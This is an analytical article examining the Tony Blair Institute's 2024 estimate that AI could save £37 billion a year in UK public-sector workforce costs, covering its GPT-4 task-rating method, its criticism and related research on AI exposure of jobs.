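# The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 estimate of what AI could save in the UK public-sector workforce

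## What did the Tony Blair Institute say AI could save?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a policy institute that Tony Blair, the UK's Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded after he left office. On 9 July 2024 it published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (the July paper). TBI estimated that artificial intelligence could save a fifth of all hours worked in the British public sector, and that the government could save about £37 billion a year after costs if ministers cut staff to match.

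TBI wrote the paper for the new Labour ministers and launched it at its annual Future of Britain conference in London, five days after Labour won the general election. TBI's press release that day, *AI means there has never been a better time to govern* (2024), listed the new health secretary, Wes Streeting, among the speakers. The July paper was one of four companions to a longer document, *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, in which TBI argued that without a change of approach taxes would have to rise by 4.5 per cent of national income (GDP) by 2040 just to stop government debt growing, and that technology offered a way to avoid this. The other three companions covered preventative health care, a digital ID and AI in schools.

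### Why the estimate starts from tasks

Economists who study automation usually split a job into tasks, because a machine rarely takes over a whole job. A benefits officer, for example, reads forms, checks records, telephones claimants and decides hard cases. Software might do most of the form-reading but none of the difficult phone calls, so economists assess each task separately and add up the results. They call the total the job's exposure, meaning the extent to which AI could help with the work or do it. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear, because exposure doesn't measure whether any employer will buy the software or dismiss anybody.

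TBI took its list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. The database covers nearly 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations, according to *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, a November 2024 TBI report that applied the same method to the private sector. TBI used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to estimate how much time AI would save on each task. TBI's definition of AI included both software, such as language models, and hardware, from sensors to advanced robots.

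### From tasks to £41 billion

The public sector employs nearly 6 million people, and their wages cost £240 billion in 2022–23. The July paper estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of their tasks. The estimated time saving is smaller, at a fifth, because people would still have to spend time on the tasks AI helps with. If affected tasks take about as long as the rest, these figures suggest that AI would roughly halve the time a typical one takes.

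A fifth of £240 billion is £48 billion, but TBI excluded 2.3 million workers in professions with severe staff shortages, including doctors, nurses, care workers and teachers of maths, science and languages. Many of them already work unpaid overtime, and TBI assumed that they would use the saved hours to do less of it and to serve the public better, with no job cuts. Excluding them reduces the saving from a fifth of the £240 billion to a sixth, or £40 billion. TBI's own figure is £41 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of GDP, and rounding accounts for the difference. This is the gross saving, the cut in the wage bill before any costs, and it assumes that the government uses AI to the full.

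Setting aside the protected workers reduces TBI's total by only a sixth, although they make up about 38 per cent of the workforce. If AI saved everyone the same share of their time, the total would fall by 38 per cent, to about £30 billion. So AI must be saving the protected professions much less time than everyone else. Of every 100 hours worked across the workforce, AI would save about 20, about 3.3 of them from the protected workers and 16.7 from the rest. That is roughly 9 per cent of the protected workers' time and 27 per cent of everyone else's.

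TBI did not publish those two rates. They are reconstructed from its totals by headcount, which treats everyone as working the same hours for the same pay. Accounting for doctors' salaries and part-time care work would change them somewhat. In the parent paper, TBI describes the one-sixth as a share of the government's whole wage bill. Reading it instead as the average saving among the unprotected workers alone would remove the gap, but would also yield only about £25 billion.

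The direction of this gap is believable. In the November report, TBI noted that education, health and social work have more limited exposure to AI, and that the public sector has many caring roles where using AI would not be ethically appropriate. It put the saving in administrative occupations at 46 per cent. But the same report estimated that AI could save more than a quarter of the time in professional occupations, so 9 per cent looks low for a group that includes doctors and teachers. Perhaps TBI set aside only some of these workers' saved time, such as the part that would replace unpaid overtime, and counted the rest as money. This is a guess, because TBI's summary gives no such rule and no rate for the protected professions. If the reconstruction is right, the £41 billion depends on AI freeing more than a quarter of the working time of some 3.7 million people.

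### Costs and timetable

TBI deducted the costs of achieving the gross saving. The full July paper lists these as data-system upgrades, specialist AI staff, the technology itself, training, and redundancy payments. They average £4 billion a year in total over the parliament that began in 2024 and £7 billion a year over the next one, then settle at about £4 billion a year. Subtracting the long-run £4 billion from the gross saving of £41 billion gives the headline net saving of £37 billion a year, or nearly 1.3 per cent of GDP.

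TBI also stated a benefit-cost ratio of 9:1 "in aggregate" and 1.8:1 over the first five years. Over those five years, costs of £4 billion a year total £20 billion. Adding the £15 billion cumulative net saving that TBI expected gives a gross benefit of £35 billion, or about 1.8 times the cost. The same calculation using only the long-run figures gives about 10:1, so the 9:1 ratio presumably includes the more expensive early years.

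In the parent paper, TBI estimated that the net saving would rise from £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament to £34 billion by the end of the next, in 2034, and later to £37 billion. Adding the £7 billion average cost to the £34 billion gives the full gross saving of £41 billion, which implies that AI would be in full use across the public sector within about ten years. TBI called the timetable ambitious. It noted that government IT projects typically take nearly four years and tend to be far narrower than this one, and that the past is "littered with examples of government technology projects that have failed to ...". It still held that the speed was up to the government.

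A figure caption in the full July paper describes the net benefits as "only somewhat sensitive" to the assumptions about cost and speed. In the long run, that is largely because running costs are small compared with the savings, so doubling them to £8 billion would still leave a net £33 billion a year. The result depends almost entirely on the estimate of time saved, and halving that estimate would reduce the net figure to below £17 billion.

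These estimates are based on AI as it stood in mid-2024. TBI also modelled a scenario in which AI keeps improving and saves a further 1 per cent of public-sector workers' time each year. The net saving then reaches 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050, and the parent paper puts the extra saving at £9 billion a year by 2040. That is modest, given that 1 per cent of the wage bill is £2.4 billion and sixteen years of such gains would multiply to £38 billion a year before costs. Slow rollout of each improvement and the exemption for short-staffed professions would explain some of the difference, though TBI did not explain the calculation in its summary.

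### Saved hours and cut posts

Saved time lowers the wage bill only if the employer ends up paying fewer people. TBI said openly that the savings arise if the government chooses to "bank" them by shrinking the workforce. Cutting a post also requires rearranging the work. If five people each save a fifth of their week, a manager has to be able to reorganise their work so that four people can do it.

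Realising the savings would mean cutting the workforce by about a sixth, which the July paper gives as "around a million workers". In the parent paper, TBI split the cuts into half a million posts in this parliament and half a million in the next. The wage bill works out at about £40,000 per employee, so the gross saving of about £40 billion is the pay for those million posts. TBI exempted 2.3 million workers, so the cuts would have to come from the remaining 3.7 million, which is more than one post in four.

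Ministers could instead spend the gain on services. TBI calculated that a saving of 1 per cent of GDP would pay for an increase of around a third in the workforce of the National Health Service (NHS). If ministers kept the saving rather than spending it, TBI calculated, government debt would be 27 percentage points of GDP lower by 2050 than on its current path. They could divide the gain between the two, but could not get both benefits in full. A government that reinvested everything would get more nurses or shorter queues, but its wage bill would be no smaller.

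On the day of the launch, the trade publication Civil Service World reported a higher number of job losses. According to *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024), TBI acknowledged that around 1.15 million jobs would go, with redundancy payments of about £24 billion at 2024 prices, or roughly £21,000 per person. If all the payments fell within the two parliaments, they would make up more than two-fifths of the roughly £55 billion TBI budgeted for those ten years. The period is uncertain, however, because the article has "two parliaments" under its headline and "two-decade period" in its text.

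Neither TBI's summary nor Dunton's article explains the sizeable difference between a million and 1.15 million. The larger number is about 19 per cent of the workforce of 6 million, closer to a fifth than to a sixth. It may cover a longer period, and it may also include posts that the government would otherwise have added, since TBI described the public sector as growing before the cuts. "About a million" is the safer description of what TBI proposed as an option.

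### Other figures near £40 billion

TBI produced several estimates in 2024 that were close to £40 billion a year, and press reports often conflated them. Some were in the July paper, and another was the value of the whole public-sector reform package, of which the workforce was one part. An earlier paper, *Governing in the Age of AI: A New Model to Transform the State*, which TBI wrote with the British AI company Faculty and published in May 2024, also gave an estimate.

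| Amount per year | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| £41 billion | Gross cut in the wage bill with AI in full use | July paper |
| £37 billion | The same cut after long-run costs | July paper |
| £37 billion | Whole reform package, by 2034 | Parent paper |
| About £40 billion | Whole reform package, "within a decade" | Launch press release |
| £40 billion | Average productivity gain over five years | May paper with Faculty |

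The two £37 billion figures match by coincidence. The package figure consists of £34 billion from the workforce, about £2 billion from the digital ID and a little over £1 billion from preventative health care, with nothing yet from education. The workforce estimate therefore made up more than nine-tenths of the total TBI offered the new government by 2034. The press release also presented the package slightly more favourably than the document behind it, in which the total passes £40 billion only by 2040.

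TBI and Faculty calculated the May figure differently, starting from a government digital unit's finding that AI could automate about a third of public-sector tasks. The public sector, excluding local government, spent £176 billion a year on staff, and a third of that is roughly £58 billion. They assumed that this gain would phase in between 2025 and 2029, which gave nearly £200 billion over five years, the number in the headline of TBI's *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024). That averages £40 billion a year. TBI presented the £40 billion as net of costs, but this average does not subtract the £1.8 billion a year that the programme would cost.

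This calculation treats a third of tasks as a third of the pay bill. It doesn't separately estimate the time saved on each task, and it exempts no professions. The closeness of May's £40 billion to July's £41 billion doesn't show that the two methods agree, because May's figure is an average over a five-year build-up and July's is the saving once the build-up is over. With AI in full use, May's figure is £58 billion and July's is £41 billion, and May's comes from a smaller pay bill.

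There are also two different figures of 40 per cent. The July paper estimated that AI could partly automate "more than 40 per cent" of tasks across the whole public sector. The other figure concerns the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system and is the subject of a separate TBI paper published the same day, *Governing in the Age of AI: Reimagining the UK Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). TechRadar's *Former PM Blair pushes AI adoption to save UK public sector billions* introduced the DWP paper and then cited the £12 billion a year that TBI expected from its whole package by the end of the parliament, with little to show that this figure came from a different document. Blair distinguished between the figures in the BBC radio interview that Dunton quoted, giving 20 per cent as the saving in workforce time across the public sector and 40 per cent as the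 share of tasks that AI could automate at the DWP.

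## How did the paper work out how much time AI would save?

TBI's staff wrote questions about the O*NET tasks and rules for answering them, gave both to GPT-4, and averaged its answers over the British workforce. TBI reused the method for its November report and describes it there step by step. Passages from the July paper that other writers have quoted add some detail about the prompts, the written instructions given to GPT-4.

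### Writing the rubric

TBI decided against having people rate the 19,281 tasks in O*NET. In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, the computer scientist Dallas Card quotes TBI's explanation that relying on experts for so many decisions "would make our analysis intractable". But the job may have been manageable. At two minutes a task, one person would need about 640 hours, or four months of full-time work, though a careful study would have several people rate each task.

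TBI first asked GPT-4, without guidance, whether AI could automate some sample tasks. The July paper said that the model "struggled with some assessments", as quoted in *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), an article in the magazine PC Gamer.

TBI therefore wrote a rubric, a set of questions and rules to guide the ratings, and refined it on a test set of about 200 tasks. Staff compared GPT-4's answers with their own expert assessments and with published research, then revised the rubric until the answers matched closely. The research included a 2023 experiment in which the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang timed professionals writing with and without ChatGPT. The finished rubric made GPT-4 take account of factors such as the ethics of using AI for a task and the surroundings in which people do it.

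Two hundred tasks are about 1 per cent of the database, or fewer than one task for every four occupations. A random sample of that size can still show whether GPT-4's ratings are too generous overall, but only if TBI knew the right answers for those tasks. If the ratings typically missed by 20 percentage points, too high as often as too low, the errors would mostly cancel over 200 tasks, and the average would be out by only a point or two. For most tasks in O*NET, nobody had timed workers with and without AI, so TBI had to rely on its own judgement.

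Refining a rubric and testing it on the same tasks is also a problem. Each revision fixes mistakes that staff noticed in those 200 tasks, so agreement will tend to be better there than on the 19,000 tasks they never looked at. Researchers usually guard against this by setting aside a second group of tasks and not using it until the rules are final. TBI mentioned only one group, both to PC Gamer and in the November report.

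### Did TBI train the model?

TBI told PC Gamer that it "trained a version of ChatGPT by prompting it with a rubric of rules". In the November report, TBI wrote that it used the 200 tasks "to fine-tune a version of GPT-4". Training, prompting and fine-tuning normally mean different things. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Fine-tuning is further training, in which a developer gives a finished model examples of questions with good answers and adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. Prompting means putting instructions in front of a question. It doesn't change the weights, so the model needs the same instructions again next time.

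TBI's description is consistent with prompting a model rather than training one. Both accounts centre on a rubric that staff rewrote by trial and error, and neither mentions changing the model's weights. PC Gamer's revised headline, which said TBI "trained its own version of ChatGPT", probably overstates what TBI did.

The 200 tasks could therefore help improve the instructions, but they couldn't change what GPT-4 had learned about AI from its training text, including any hype. The July paper presents that training as an advantage. In a passage on studies that use ChatGPT to make such assessments, it describes the model as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", because the model learned from the knowledge of a great many people. But crowds guess well when their members make different mistakes, which then cancel out. People who write about AI read one another, so they may share the same mistakes.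 In 2023 very few of them had measured how long a council officer takes to write a letter, and GPT-4 couldn't make up for the missing measurements by combining their opinions.

### Two rounds of questions

After settling the rubric, TBI ran all 19,281 tasks through GPT-4 in two rounds. In the first, the model categorised each task by features that TBI thought would affect whether AI could do it. These presumably included ethics and the working environment, since TBI names both as factors in the rubric. They probably also included whether the work is mental or physical and whether it is routine, because the results differ sharply between those types of work.

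TBI used these categories to generate a second prompt for each task, which included an initial assessment of whether AI was likely to be able to do the task. GPT-4 then chose a type of AI tool, estimated how much time it would save and judged whether it would be worth its cost.

Putting the initial assessment into the second prompt should make the answers more consistent, but it also carries over mistakes from the first round. A model given an assessment that AI can probably do a task will tend to estimate a saving to match, so the second round is not an independent check on the first. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happened because, as Card notes, TBI did not give enough detail for anyone to replicate the results.

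Because of the ethics question, the estimate depends partly on a judgement about what AI should do. TBI says, for example, that replacing judges would not be appropriate. Most people would agree, but a government with stricter or looser views about AI in policing or social work would get a different total from the same technology.

TBI sorted the tools into five types, in order to work out how much investment each saving would need:

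| Type of tool | Some of TBI's examples |
|---|---|
| Free AI tools | ChatGPT, Google's Gemini |
| Low-cost AI software | Microsoft Copilot, payroll systems, scheduling assistants |
| Bespoke AI systems | A McKinsey chatbot trained on the firm's own documents |
| Low-cost sensory devices | Microphones for transcription, cameras for remote inspection |
| High-cost equipment and robotics | Medical scanners, drones, warehouse robots |

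TBI also used the types as a filter. GPT-4 could not name a suitable tool for a limited number of tasks, and TBI discarded the time savings for those tasks, reasoning that the technology might not exist yet. The filter is sensible but probably catches few errors, because language models tend to give some answer when a prompt asks for one.

According to the November report, TBI also ignored savings from high-cost equipment in any occupation where those savings came to less than 10 per cent of working time, because such equipment only pays for itself if people use it intensively. This rule makes the estimate more cautious, and it contributes to TBI's finding that most of the savings come from software.

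### From 40 per cent of tasks to a fifth of the time

TBI next combined the task ratings into a saving for each occupation. It gave each task a weight equal to its share of working time, so the calculation is:

*saving for the occupation = the sum, over all its tasks, of (share of working time spent on the task × share of that time AI would save)*

An invented example shows how this works for a council officer who handles parking permits and works 40 hours a week. None of the entries below comes from TBI.

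| Task | Hours a week | First-round category | Tool type | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check applications | 10 | Routine mental work | Bespoke system | 6 |
| Write decision letters | 6 | Routine mental work | Free tool | 2 |
| Inspect parking bays | 8 | Physical work outdoors | High-cost equipment | 2, then 0 |
| Talk to angry residents | 10 | Personal contact | None | 0 |
| Decide hardship cases | 6 | Ethically sensitive | None | 0 |

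In the second round, GPT-4 estimates that AI would save 60 per cent of the time spent on applications (six hours) and a third of the time spent on letters (two hours). It also estimates that a drone would save two hours of inspections, but the hardware rule excludes this saving because it is only 5 per cent of the officer's week. That leaves two tasks out of five, or 40 per cent, that AI helps with. AI would save eight of the 16 hours those tasks take, which is a fifth of the 40-hour week and roughly the same proportion as in TBI's totals.

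Changing a single entry can change the result substantially. If AI saved only 30 per cent of the time on applications, the total would fall from eight hours to five, or 12.5 per cent of the week. It would also fall to five hours if the 60 per cent were right but the officer spent five hours on applications instead of ten, and the other five with residents. An error in the time weights therefore distorts the total as much as an error of the same proportion in GPT-4's ratings.

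The weights are uncertain too. O*NET's surveys record how often workers do a task, on a scale from once a year or less to hourly or more, but not how long it takes each time. Anyone who turns these answers into shares of working time has to assume how long each task takes. The simplest assumption is that all tasks in an occupation take equally long, which would give a weekly three-minute form the same weight as a weekly three-hour meeting.

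Finally, TBI merged the occupation results with the UK Labour Force Survey, a large household survey that records what jobs people do. It could then weight each occupation by how common it is and arrive at its public-sector average of a fifth. The task lists were still American, so the calculation assumes that a British benefits officer does the same tasks as a US counterpart, who works under a different welfare system. O*NET also assigns everybody in an occupation the same bundle of tasks, so an officer who only hears appeals gets the same saving as one who only checks forms. This second problem matters less for a national average, as long as the bundle is about right for the typical worker. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) addresses both problems with an index that combines language-model ratings with British workers' own reports of how important each task is in their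 job.

Averaging across thousands of tasks will cancel out many of GPT-4's individual mistakes, but a consistent bias would remain however many tasks it rated. If GPT-4 overstated every saving by a quarter, the true figure would be 16 per cent of working time rather than TBI's 20. Outside evidence on whether the ratings are too high or too low overall is therefore more valuable than any number of extra tasks.

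### How TBI checked the ratings

TBI says it ran several checks on the finished ratings to confirm that they matched real-world evidence. The ranking of occupations, at least, looks believable. In the November report, telemarketers save nearly 60 per cent of their time and motorcycle mechanics almost none. In the July paper, according to Card, ambulance staff, probation officers and elected representatives rank low, while administrative and secretarial occupations rank high. But the estimates could all be too high even if the ranking is right, because it is much easier to see that a secretary's job is more exposed than a paramedic's than to say whether the secretary would save 20 per cent or 45 per cent of their time.

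The July paper includes one check on the size of the estimated savings, which compares the estimates for two occupations with the results of an experiment on closely related tasks. TBI's method gave a time saving of 24.7 per cent for management analysts, which is O*NET's name for management consultants, and 19.5 per cent for project management specialists. TBI called these figures "very close to the empirical results from the study".

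The study is probably *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. This is an inference from its subject and its main result on speed, which was that consultants with GPT-4 finished their tasks about 25 per cent faster. The November report does cite the experiment, but for its evidence on the quality of work.

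If this is the right study, the match supports TBI's estimate less than it appears to. Dell'Acqua and colleagues got their figure from exercises they had chosen as within GPT-4's abilities. On another exercise, chosen as beyond its abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were more likely to get the answer wrong. TBI's 24.7 per cent is a saving across the whole job, including client meetings and interviews. If work like the chosen exercises takes up half of a consultant's week, a 25 per cent saving on it would free 12.5 per cent of the consultant's time, and TBI's figure would be right only if AI saved just as much on the other half. One would expect the figure for the whole job to be clearly lower than the experimental one, so the close match, if anything, suggests that TBI's method overestimates the saving.

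TBI could reply that the consultants had only a chatbot, whereas its estimate covers all five types of tool, and that transcription or scheduling software might save time in the parts of the job that the experiment left out. That could be true, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't test those tools.

The consultant experiment may also not have been new evidence. TBI refined its rubric by comparing GPT-4's answers with published studies, and it named Noy and Zhang as one example. If the consultant experiment was another, TBI had already adjusted the rubric to match it, so the later agreement doesn't confirm that the rubric is accurate. If TBI kept the experiment aside until the rubric was final, the comparison is a real test, though of only two occupations, both of them desk jobs. TBI repeated the same two percentages in the technical annex to its November report, so they added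 no new support for its private-sector estimate.

Some of the method's simplifications push the estimate up, but counting only time leaves out a possible benefit. TBI noted in November that AI may also improve the quality of people's work, particularly that of less able workers. A benefits office that made fewer mistakes would be better off even if its staff saved no time at first.

A stronger test would time people on a broad range of O*NET tasks with and without AI, and would hide the results from whoever was writing the rubric. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since piloted a study of this general kind, in which people work on O*NET-based tasks under controlled conditions.

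## What did critics object to, and how did the institute answer?

The criticism began on 10 July, the day after the launch, when the American technology news site 404 Media published *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. The site reported that the prediction "was made by ChatGPT", and that Politico, TechRadar and Forbes were among the outlets that had covered it. On 11 July, PC Gamer pointed out that several outlets had repeated the findings without mentioning ChatGPT, and wondered whether Blair knew where his numbers came from.

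TBI contacted the magazine, which added TBI's reply to the top of its story the next day. TBI said that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results", that it had built on academic papers and empirical research, and that Blair had been fully aware of the method.

Alex Hern then reported in the Guardian's TechScape newsletter that TBI had quietly updated its paper with an eight-page appendix defending the method. A 44-page version of the July paper has a technical annex starting on page 30, which probably includes the material Hern meant. TBI's comparison of its ratings with the consultant experiment seems to come from that annex. If so, TBI may have published its main check on the size of the savings only after the criticism had started.

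### What TBI asked GPT-4 to do

Some later accounts made the method sound cruder than it was. According to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* (2024), on the trade site Consultancy.uk, TBI took 20,000 tasks and "then fed the data to ChatGPT". A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) wrote that the researchers "ask ChatGPT". Both left out the rubric and the test set of 200 tasks. TBI's staff did the later calculations, and nothing in TBI's account suggests that anyone asked GPT-4 how many jobs the government could cut or how much money it would save. Card's description of a process with no human estimates also needs correcting, because TBI compared the test answers with expert assessments.

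But the critics' main charge is accurate. GPT-4 estimated the time saving for each of the other 19,000 or so tasks, and the £41 billion comes from adding up those estimates. TBI has not said that anyone reviewed them individually.

### Is a language model's output evidence?

Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told 404 Media that TBI's researchers might as well have used a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. PC Gamer reprinted a longer comment in which she dismissed the idea that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways could make its answers reliable. She argued that the model produces synthetic text and that "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis".

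TBI's answer was that it had checked the rubric against experts and published experiments.

Bender is right about the two rounds of prompts, because the second round added no new facts about any workplace. TBI has a better case on the rubric, since experts and experiments provide information from outside the model. But TBI didn't say in its statement how closely GPT-4 had matched them.

The Magic 8 Ball comparison is a stronger criticism, because the toy's answers have no connection with the question. Researchers can check whether the same is true of a language model by comparing its ratings with people's ratings and with where workers actually use AI.

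### Can anyone rate a task out of context?

Michael Veale, who works on technology law and policy at University College London, objected that there is no evidence that a language model can judge which tasks can be automated. He also argued that government tasks are tied to law, shared standards and routines.

Drafting a letter that refuses a benefit claim looks highly exposed to AI because a chatbot can do it in seconds. The letter also has to give the correct legal grounds, and a tribunal may read it months later. If an officer has to check every draft against the case file, the checking uses up some of the time saved. A list of tasks drawn up before offices had chatbots may not include that checking. The Taipei Times columnist had a similar worry about the NHS, whose trusts and administrative layers make it a poor fit for an American database.

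Veale's second argument would apply just as much if TBI had hired people to do the rating. Card argued more generally that much of the mockery focused on GPT-4's unreliability, as though experts would have solved the problem. Card was willing to say that current AI alone couldn't do one O*NET task, fitting new tumblers into a lock. But Card found it unclear what it would mean for AI to "do" another, compiling and analysing data on things like drainage for environmental reports. People almost certainly use some kind of AI for that already, and better tools would change the task itself.

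TBI's rubric partly addresses Veale's objection, because it made GPT-4 consider ethics and the working environment. That helps to exclude tasks that AI shouldn't do at all. It is much less useful for estimating how much AI would still save on the remaining tasks once they have to fit in with other people's work.

### Is an hour saved worth an hour's pay?

In *Code Dependency*, an essay in the political journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies (2026) wrote that TBI had attracted ridicule for using ChatGPT and for calculating the cost savings "as like for like". Eleanor Shearer had previously worked for TBI. The essay doesn't develop the objection, and its footnote cites the wrong paper, the one TBI wrote with Faculty in May. "Like for like" fits the May calculation better than the July one, which at least estimated the time saved on each task.

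The July paper treats an hour saved as an hour's pay saved. It appears to have valued the hours at roughly average pay, since it equates a sixth of working time with about a sixth of the wage bill. The largest savings are in administrative jobs, which tend to pay less than average. If the people who left earned a fifth less than average, the gross saving would be about £33 billion. Savings among well-paid professionals would raise that figure.

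TBI had said from the start that the savings depend on ministers choosing to cut the workforce. In November, it made a very different assumption about private firms. In the scenario it considered most likely, only a quarter of the time saved leads to job losses, because firms keep most of the affected workers and use them to expand output or develop new products. If public employers behaved the same way, about £10 billion of the £41 billion would come from a lower wage bill, and the rest would take the form of more or better services. The one-quarter figure doesn't automatically apply to the public sector, because a government can decide to cut posts in a way that thousands of separate firms can't.

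### Who pays for TBI?

Aaron Bastani of the left-wing outlet Novara Media wrote on X that TBI's largest donor was Larry Ellison, the executive chair of the software and data-centre company Oracle. The Consultancy.uk article repeated this and put Ellison's donations at more than $100 million. Oracle could profit if the government spent heavily on AI infrastructure, so there is a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to check the estimate closely, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong or by how much.

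The same article compared TBI's method to asking a management consultant whether a company needs consultants. The comparison is a bit loose, because GPT-4 doesn't earn money from its answer. Hype about AI in its training text is a likelier source of bias.

### Does the exact number matter?

TBI also argued that every method has trade-offs and pointed out that Blair had told the conference "there is no definitive precision in these types of predictive figures". Both points are fair. Human ratings would have cost more and would still have been matters of judgement. But the caution was easy to miss, because Blair also told the audience there was "only one game changer", the technological revolution, as Clarke (2024) reported for Politico, and TBI published its estimated savings to the nearest billion pounds.

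Hern thought the broad finding was probably right, but that TBI had no better support for its estimate of 40 per cent of tasks than for 30 or 50 per cent. If the time saved is proportional to the share of tasks, 30 per cent would give a gross saving of about £31 billion a year and 50 per cent about £51 billion.

A £20 billion gap matters if ministers base their plans on the number. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has since warned that a single productivity estimate "can contribute to decisions to spend billions", according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*.

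### How well do language models rate tasks?

Bender's view implies that GPT-4's ratings are uninformative, while Hern's implies that they are somewhat informative but not enough to support a specific estimate. A study that OpenAI researchers and others published a year before TBI's paper helps to decide between these views, because it used both human raters and GPT-4.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half without reducing quality. The possible answers were no, yes with a chatbot alone, or yes but only with extra software built around the model. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks then in O*NET. The researchers, along with contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, rated about 2,000 broader work activities and some of the individual tasks. The team matched the two sets of ratings task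 by task.

| What the raters had to agree on | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot alone is enough | 80.8% | about 75% | 0.22 |
| Which of the three groups the task belongs in | 65.6% | about 39% | 0.59 |
| Whether a chatbot or extra software is enough | 82.1% | about 50% | 0.65 |

The chance figures don't appear in the study but can be calculated from its averages. Humans and GPT-4 each put only about 15 per cent of tasks in the chatbot-alone group. Two raters answering at random in those proportions would still agree three-quarters of the time, mostly by both saying no, so the 80.8 per cent agreement is much less impressive than it looks. The 82.1 per cent agreement on the broader question is far above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a Magic 8 Ball.

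Some of this agreement arose because Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted GPT-4's rubric to bring the model's answers closer to a set of human labels, much as TBI later did with its 200 tasks.

The averages also suggest that a model might overestimate exposure when the question includes software that could be built around a language model. GPT-4's ratings were no higher than the humans' for chatbots alone, but with such software included, GPT-4 rated 56 per cent of tasks as exposed and the humans 47 per cent. TBI's estimate relies heavily on tools of that kind, such as bespoke systems trained on an organisation's own data. If the humans were more accurate and TBI's ratings err in the same direction as GPT-4's, TBI's total is too high.

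Eloundou and colleagues noticed that humans and the model tended to have trouble with certain kinds of work, although they didn't study this rigorously. One was work where rules or norms call for human oversight or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling. Another was meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. Public services involve a lot of both, and this is close to Veale's worry.

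Agreement between humans and GPT-4 doesn't show that either is right. The human raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't done the jobs they were rating, and Eloundou and colleagues said that neither set of ratings should count as the truth. People and models can also make the same mistake, because both learn about AI from much the same articles and demonstrations. If both estimate that a chatbot will halve the time it takes to write a care plan, and it actually saves a tenth, only timing the work will reveal the error.

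Golo Henseke of University College London and colleagues came closer to an outside test with their British index, the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability that a language model would save at least 25 per cent of the time spent on each of 44 general work activities, beyond what existing tools already save, in each of 25 groups of occupations. They repeated the ratings five times and got nearly identical answers, which shows that the ratings are consistent but not that they are accurate.

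Henseke and colleagues then compared the index with what workers reported in a national survey in 2023–24. When a worker who uses AI is paired at random with one who doesn't, the AI user has the higher score about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also looked at conversations with Claude that Anthropic released after Gemini's training data ended. Jobs that Gemini had rated as suited to chatbots involved more of the tasks people brought to Claude. Gemini couldn't have copied that result from its training text, so this is decent evidence that a language model can distinguish more exposed jobs from less exposed ones.

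The index built by Henseke and colleagues is weaker evidence about how exposed the average job is. When they tried OpenAI's original rubric, average exposure rose from 0.40 to 0.54, and the index became worse at predicting who uses AI. One would expect lower scores from the OpenAI rubric, because it is stricter and requires AI to halve the time a task takes. If rewording the rubric can raise the average by a third, that would be a serious problem for an estimate in pounds.

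GAISI and TBI differ most on how much time AI saves on each task. Henseke and colleagues found that AI, including software built around language models, could help with 53 per cent of the average job's activities. TBI put the share at around half in the private sector. But a literal reading of GAISI gives a saving of 6 to 13 per cent of working time, while TBI's figure for the whole economy is up to 22.9 per cent. GAISI's range assumes that AI saves exactly 25 per cent of the time spent on every exposed activity, the minimum for an activity to count as exposed, whereas TBI's private-sector totals imply nearly 50 per cent. GAISI also leaves out robots and sensors, so its range is probably too low as an estimate of everything TBI meant by AI.

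None of these checks can show which estimate of the time saved per task is right. The survey counts a worker as an AI user whether a chatbot saves them ten minutes a week or a whole day. Hern's position therefore holds up best. The ratings are informative about which jobs AI can help with, but nobody has validated them as a measure of how much it can help, which TBI needed to know.

### The same method in November

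Despite the criticism, TBI used the method again in its November report, which estimated that AI could save 23.8 per cent of private-sector working time. The technical annex repeats parts of the July defence almost word for word.

TBI was more open about the uncertainty this time. It called the assessment "necessarily speculative" and gave ranges, with 1 to 3 million jobs ultimately displaced and national income 5 to 14 per cent higher by 2050. The ranges come from scenarios that differ in assumptions such as how fast firms adopt AI and how many workers they keep. All of them start from GPT-4's task ratings, including the one TBI thought most likely, in which AI adds more than £300 billion a year to national income.

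## Does later evidence support the estimate?

The best support for TBI's estimate would be timings showing that public-sector staff do the same work faster with AI. If AI saves a fifth of their time, as TBI estimates, staff in a good trial should save roughly 89 minutes of a standard 7.4-hour civil service day. Support for the estimated £37 billion saving would also require government accounts showing that spending then fell.

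### Other task ratings

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has studied how public-sector workers in Great Britain spend their time. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated that they spend about 41 per cent of it on activities that generative AI could support. The share was 49 per cent in education and 33 per cent in healthcare. It was 46 per cent for back-office staff, compared with 38 per cent for frontline staff.

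Time-use data is a better starting point than O*NET's frequency ratings, but the time AI could support differs from the time it would save. According to Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, a June 2025 announcement of the findings, teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning, and AI could support up to 75 per cent of that time, or about 75 minutes. A teacher would save about 37 minutes if AI halved the supported work, but only seven or eight if it cut that work by a tenth.

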